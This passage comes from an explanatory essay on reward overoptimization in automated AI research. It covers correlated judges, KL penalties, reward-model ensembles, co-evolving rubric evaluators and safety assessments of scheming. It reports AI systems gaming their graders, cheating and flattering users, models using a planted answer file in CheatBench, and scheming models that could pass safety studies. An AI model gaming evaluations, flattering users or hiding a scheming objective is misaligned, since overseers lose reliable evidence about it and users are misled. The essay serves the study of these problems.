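The judge in the last section's audit passed 45% of bad answers and failed about 4% of good ones. The developer could add a second, equally accurate judge and keep only the answers that both pass. If the two judges err independently, this lets through only 20% of bad answers, but it rejects about 7% of good ones. If they make the same mistakes, the second judge changes neither rate.

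Independent evaluators are hard to find. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Hossain and colleagues made a panel of leading models more independent by adding smaller models, but the panel's verdicts became less accurate. Training then reduces whatever independence the evaluators had. If a policy is rewarded only when two judges both pass an answer, training favors the mistakes that both miss. A developer who wants an independent check therefore has to keep at least one evaluator out of training, which means the policy can't learn from it.

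Shared errors also matter when people combine many studies into one judgment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research behind an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They worry that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct within its own scope.

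Papers that share an assumption can provide much weaker evidence than independent ones. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the next model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a one-in-five chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as one that isn't scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, and it stays above one in six however many more papers rely on that theory.

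Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, for example when two papers use the same technique. Bowkis and colleagues expect other shared assumptions to stay hidden, because the agents share weights and training data, and the human reviewers share biases. A developer could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### More optimization pressure

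Automation makes attempts cheap. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run each research agent and $150 an hour to each human researcher, so the same budget buys about 37 times as many hours of search from agents as from humans. A developer doesn't have to spend the savings on more search, but usually has a reason to.

The standard precaution, a penalty on KL divergence, has shown modest benefits. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made a policy stop moving sooner but did not improve its gold score at any given distance from the start, much like ending training early. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse in gold scores. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Raising the share of frank answers from 1% to 90% adds as much KL divergence as the same increase in flattering answers,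 so a tight limit prevents improvement as well as harm.

Stopping early can work well if the developer knows when to stop. In the loosely constrained runs by Rafailov and colleagues, the models were at their best after about a quarter of the training data, and stopping there would also have saved compute. But finding that point requires a score the developer can trust. A human audit of 200 answers can miss a drop of several points, and a gold judge won't show the drop if the policy has learned to fool it.

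A third precaution is to train several reward models and use the lowest score for each answer. In this invented example, five reward models score four answers to the restaurant question.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Padded | 9, 9, 10, 3, 9 | 8.0 | 3 |
| Flattering | 9, 8, 9, 9, 8 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Excellent but unusual | 9, 9, 5, 9, 9 | 8.2 | 5 |

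Using the lowest score puts the padded answer below the frank one, because one of the models penalized the padding. It doesn't help with the flattering answer, which all five models score too high. It also rejects the excellent answer, because one model had no similar answers in its training data and gave it a low score.

Experiments have found much the same. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with pessimistic ensembles. In best-of-n selection, the ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), however, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members make similar errors.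 Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, but separate pretraining takes far more compute.

These precautions apply to a single training run, but they don't restrict a search over training methods, where automation adds much of the new pressure. Even if all 1,601 methods that Anthropic's agents proposed had stayed within a strict KL limit, choosing the highest-scoring one would still have favored methods that got lucky or exploited a benchmark. The corresponding remedies for a search are to cap the number of scored attempts and to give the winner a fresh test.

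### Fresh human evidence

The proxy gap can stay small even when the first three premises hold. Suppose each round of training adds 3 points to the gap, and a correction based on new human evidence then removes a quarter of it. Just before each correction, the gap settles at

3 / 0.25 = 12 points

If automation lets the developer run two rounds between corrections, and each correction still removes a quarter of the gap, the gap settles at 24 points. It settles lower if each correction removes half. Without any corrections, it keeps growing. Real gaps won't grow this regularly, but the example shows why the amount of automation alone doesn't determine whether the link weakens; much depends on whether corrections keep pace with training.

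Human reviewers may not keep up with automated research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Lermen also expects reviewers to check less carefully after several rounds in which nothing was wrong, as people do with other kinds of automation.

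People can measure a common fault from a sample, so the reading estimate is less damaging than it looks. A random audit of 200 outputs has about the same margin of error whether there are 10,000 outputs or ten billion. But sampling fails for rare disasters and for faults that no single output reveals. To test reviewers for complacency, a developer can have one team hide known errors in the research and count how many the reviewers catch, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for automated research programs.

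New human labels are the most direct correction, but they are expensive and their returns diminish quickly. Under the √min(log M, K) law, doubling the gain possible with 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons. Labels on the current policy's outputs are probably more useful than additional labels on old outputs because they can reveal flaws the policy has only recently begun to exploit, though they don't help when the raters share those flaws.

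Rotating held-out tests prevents a policy or a search from adapting to any one of them, but someone has to keep making new tests. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. By that standard, a benchmark that is suitable now may be too easy for the next model.

Agents can write benchmarks too, but so far they do it much better with human help. In AutoBenchmark, an experiment by Li and colleagues at Meta, an agent built sets of ten research tasks and revised each set over ten rounds to make it harder. The agent had to show that each task was possible by supplying a solution that scored at least 0.9, and model judges checked whether the tasks were valid. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the revisions, scored on the final versions; lower scores mean harder tests.

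| Subject of the benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors' replies answer reviewers' criticisms | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Same | Detailed, with selected sources | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Same | Detailed, with selected sources | 84.4 |

The 98.0 comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The comparisons within each subject are fairer, though ten tasks is a small number. The judges also caught problems that a score alone would not explain, such as a version of one benchmark whose supposedly neutral evidence files contained the answers. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as they improve.

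Feedback from deployment is plentiful and covers situations that no tester thought of. Some of it records real outcomes, such as whether a software project kept a patch. But many outcomes take years to appear, and faster signals can mislead, as users' thumbs-up ratings did in the GPT-4o episode.

### Evaluators that change with the policy

A fixed evaluator can go out of date as the policy improves, because more answers meet all of its criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, a July 2026 paper from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, proposes updating the evaluator along with the policy. One model reads a set of the policy's current answers and writes yes-or-no criteria for them, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A second model, which never changes, applies the criteria. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

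The system trains the rubric writer to find criteria on which the answers differ. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns

v × (1 − v)

before weighting. If all eight of a policy's answers to the restaurant question warn about the risk, a criterion that checks for the warning earns 0. One that checks whether the answer asks how much the user can afford to lose earns the maximum of 0.25 if four of the eight do. However, a criterion about bullet points also earns 0.25 if half of the answers use them, and so does one that rewards the worse half. This part of the reward has no information about which answers are better.

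That information comes from lists of answers already ranked from best to worst, called anchors. The rubric writer receives only the policy's answers, and the second model then applies the rubric to the anchors for the same prompt. The rubric writer gets a higher reward when the scores follow the known ranking.

A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters won 38.5% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark before training and 67.1% after training with a rubric writer of the same size. It won 58.5% when a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers. A second experiment isolated the effect of updating the rubric writer, which this comparison does not. The researchers trained the improved policy further with either the old rubric writer or one updated on the policy's latest answers. The updated one produced larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks.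 Continuing to train the rubric writer on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse.

This is good evidence that evaluators become outdated, but weaker evidence that updating them keeps a policy close to H, because the experiment had only two rounds and language models graded the results. The policy also improved on math, science and coding tests it had not trained for, which is harder to explain as exploiting a judge's biases.

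The anchors contained little fresh human evidence, because they came from Nectar, a public dataset ranked by GPT-4. Removing them lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separating answers lowered it to 52.7%. Anchors may matter more over many rounds, when the policy and the evaluator have had time to develop shared blind spots, but the experiment was too short to test this. Updating the evaluator keeps scores informative about current answers, but without new human rankings it does not address the fourth premise.

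The method also slows training, because two models have to run in sequence to score each set of answers. Tencent still uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison, the model increased the number of searches, the time users spent and their positive reactions, though Tencent did not publish the size of the increases. These measures are fresh human data, but they are also proxies, since people may search more because the answers are useful or because the first answer did not help.

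### Tasks that people cannot check

All of these corrections rely on people recognizing good work when they examine it closely. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are concerned with tasks where people can't do this. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main example of the second kind is deciding what a test on today's models implies about a much more capable model.

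More labels don't help with such tasks, and training on them can make the work look better than it is. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. In a batch of research with 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, they find 46 errors and miss 14. If training on their verdicts removes only the obvious errors, the reviewers find one error in the next batch and miss nine. The research has improved, but missed errors have fallen by only 36%, while errors found have fallen by 98%. Bowkis and colleagues fear that continued training could also make errors harder to spot.

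Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Flaws would spread further if agents began to design their own metrics, because later research would optimize for those metrics. Later work eventually exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment research a developer might release a dangerous model before that happens.

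Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. A developer could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, but confirming this requires checking the hard tasks. Or the developer could break a hard judgment into easier parts, for example by having two models debate and asking a person to judge only the disputed step. Some parts would still need expert judgment, and existing methods don't combine uncertain, correlated answers well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing both approaches on questions with known answers, such as problems that only experts can grade.

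To avoid this difficulty, Chen and colleagues chose problems where a benchmark decides whether a method works. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. In their experiments, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. If that holds more widely, the scarce human contribution is designing evaluations, which is also where the AutoBenchmark agents needed help.

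This division of labor leaves people to decide whether a benchmark measures what matters, a job that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. But the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues name unknown failures, for which no benchmark exists, as an open problem. They also expect progress on alignment to slow when failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test will take much longer.

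Christiano is more pessimistic. According to BetaKit, he told reporters that reinforcement learning from human feedback "will probably break down at some point" and that people will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (November 2026) described the current situation as "an escalating conflict with the AI systems we build". According to the hosts' introduction to these lectures, he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying and manipulating people. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

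According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

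Recent measurements give mixed support to the fear that models are learning to game their graders. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hacked in Gray Swan's test, so more capable models don't have to cheat more. But the rate depends heavily on the test, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence that a model has no tendency to cheat. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gives models hard tasks and leaves a file with the finished answer where they can find it. An Astra model used the file in 48.2% of trials, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Grok 4.6 used it in 81.5%, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. The models weren't told not to use the file, so some of this may be reasonable behavior.

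### Capability can grow while the connection loosens

The writer Tom Reed also expects Goodhart's law to undermine automated research, but his claim is about capability. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that an AI improving itself in an isolated data center would raise its benchmark scores without becoming generally superintelligent. He thinks models get good at what they can practice. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but does not record anyone doing it, and he doubts that a simulation could supply what is missing. For example, information about what people want from a product may not exist until they can buy it. He proposes deploying models widely and learning from the results.

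As evidence, Reed cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, and he suggests that a model's score can rise even if no more of its patches are good enough to merge. METR's data support only a weaker claim, because merge rates also rose, though probably more slowly than test scores. Reed treats coding as an exception, because the text that models learn from is the work itself. His argument is strongest for jobs such as running a company, where a data center has no good substitute for the real outcome.

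Christiano disagrees about the consequences. In Patel's summary, he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If its strengths included programming and AI research, where automated checks are relatively good, the system could be dangerous even if Reed is right about most other jobs.

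Neither forecast about capability settles whether a system will do what people want. A developer could train the advice assistant to predict which restaurants will fail, checking its predictions against real business records. The assistant might become very good at this, but if the developer also rewards it for high user ratings, it could use the same skill to work out which users will be happier with reassurance than with a warning. Its connection to H would then weaken even though it had become more capable.

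Lermen expects automation to produce this kind of split on a large scale, because capability research has clear metrics and alignment research mostly does not. The argument rests partly on the claim that a model cannot fake high performance on capability tests, which is too strong, since OpenAI found models reproducing SWE-bench solutions from memory. But a developer can at least run new code or check a new proof, and there is no comparable test of whether a model would be honest in an untested situation.

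Reed's remedy is deployment, which could widen the split. For him, the tests that count in the end are "the voter, the customer, the economy, and the bottom line". These would expose an assistant that can't do the work, but they are less likely to expose one that does the work well and also flatters its customers, since customers may reward both the work and the flattery.
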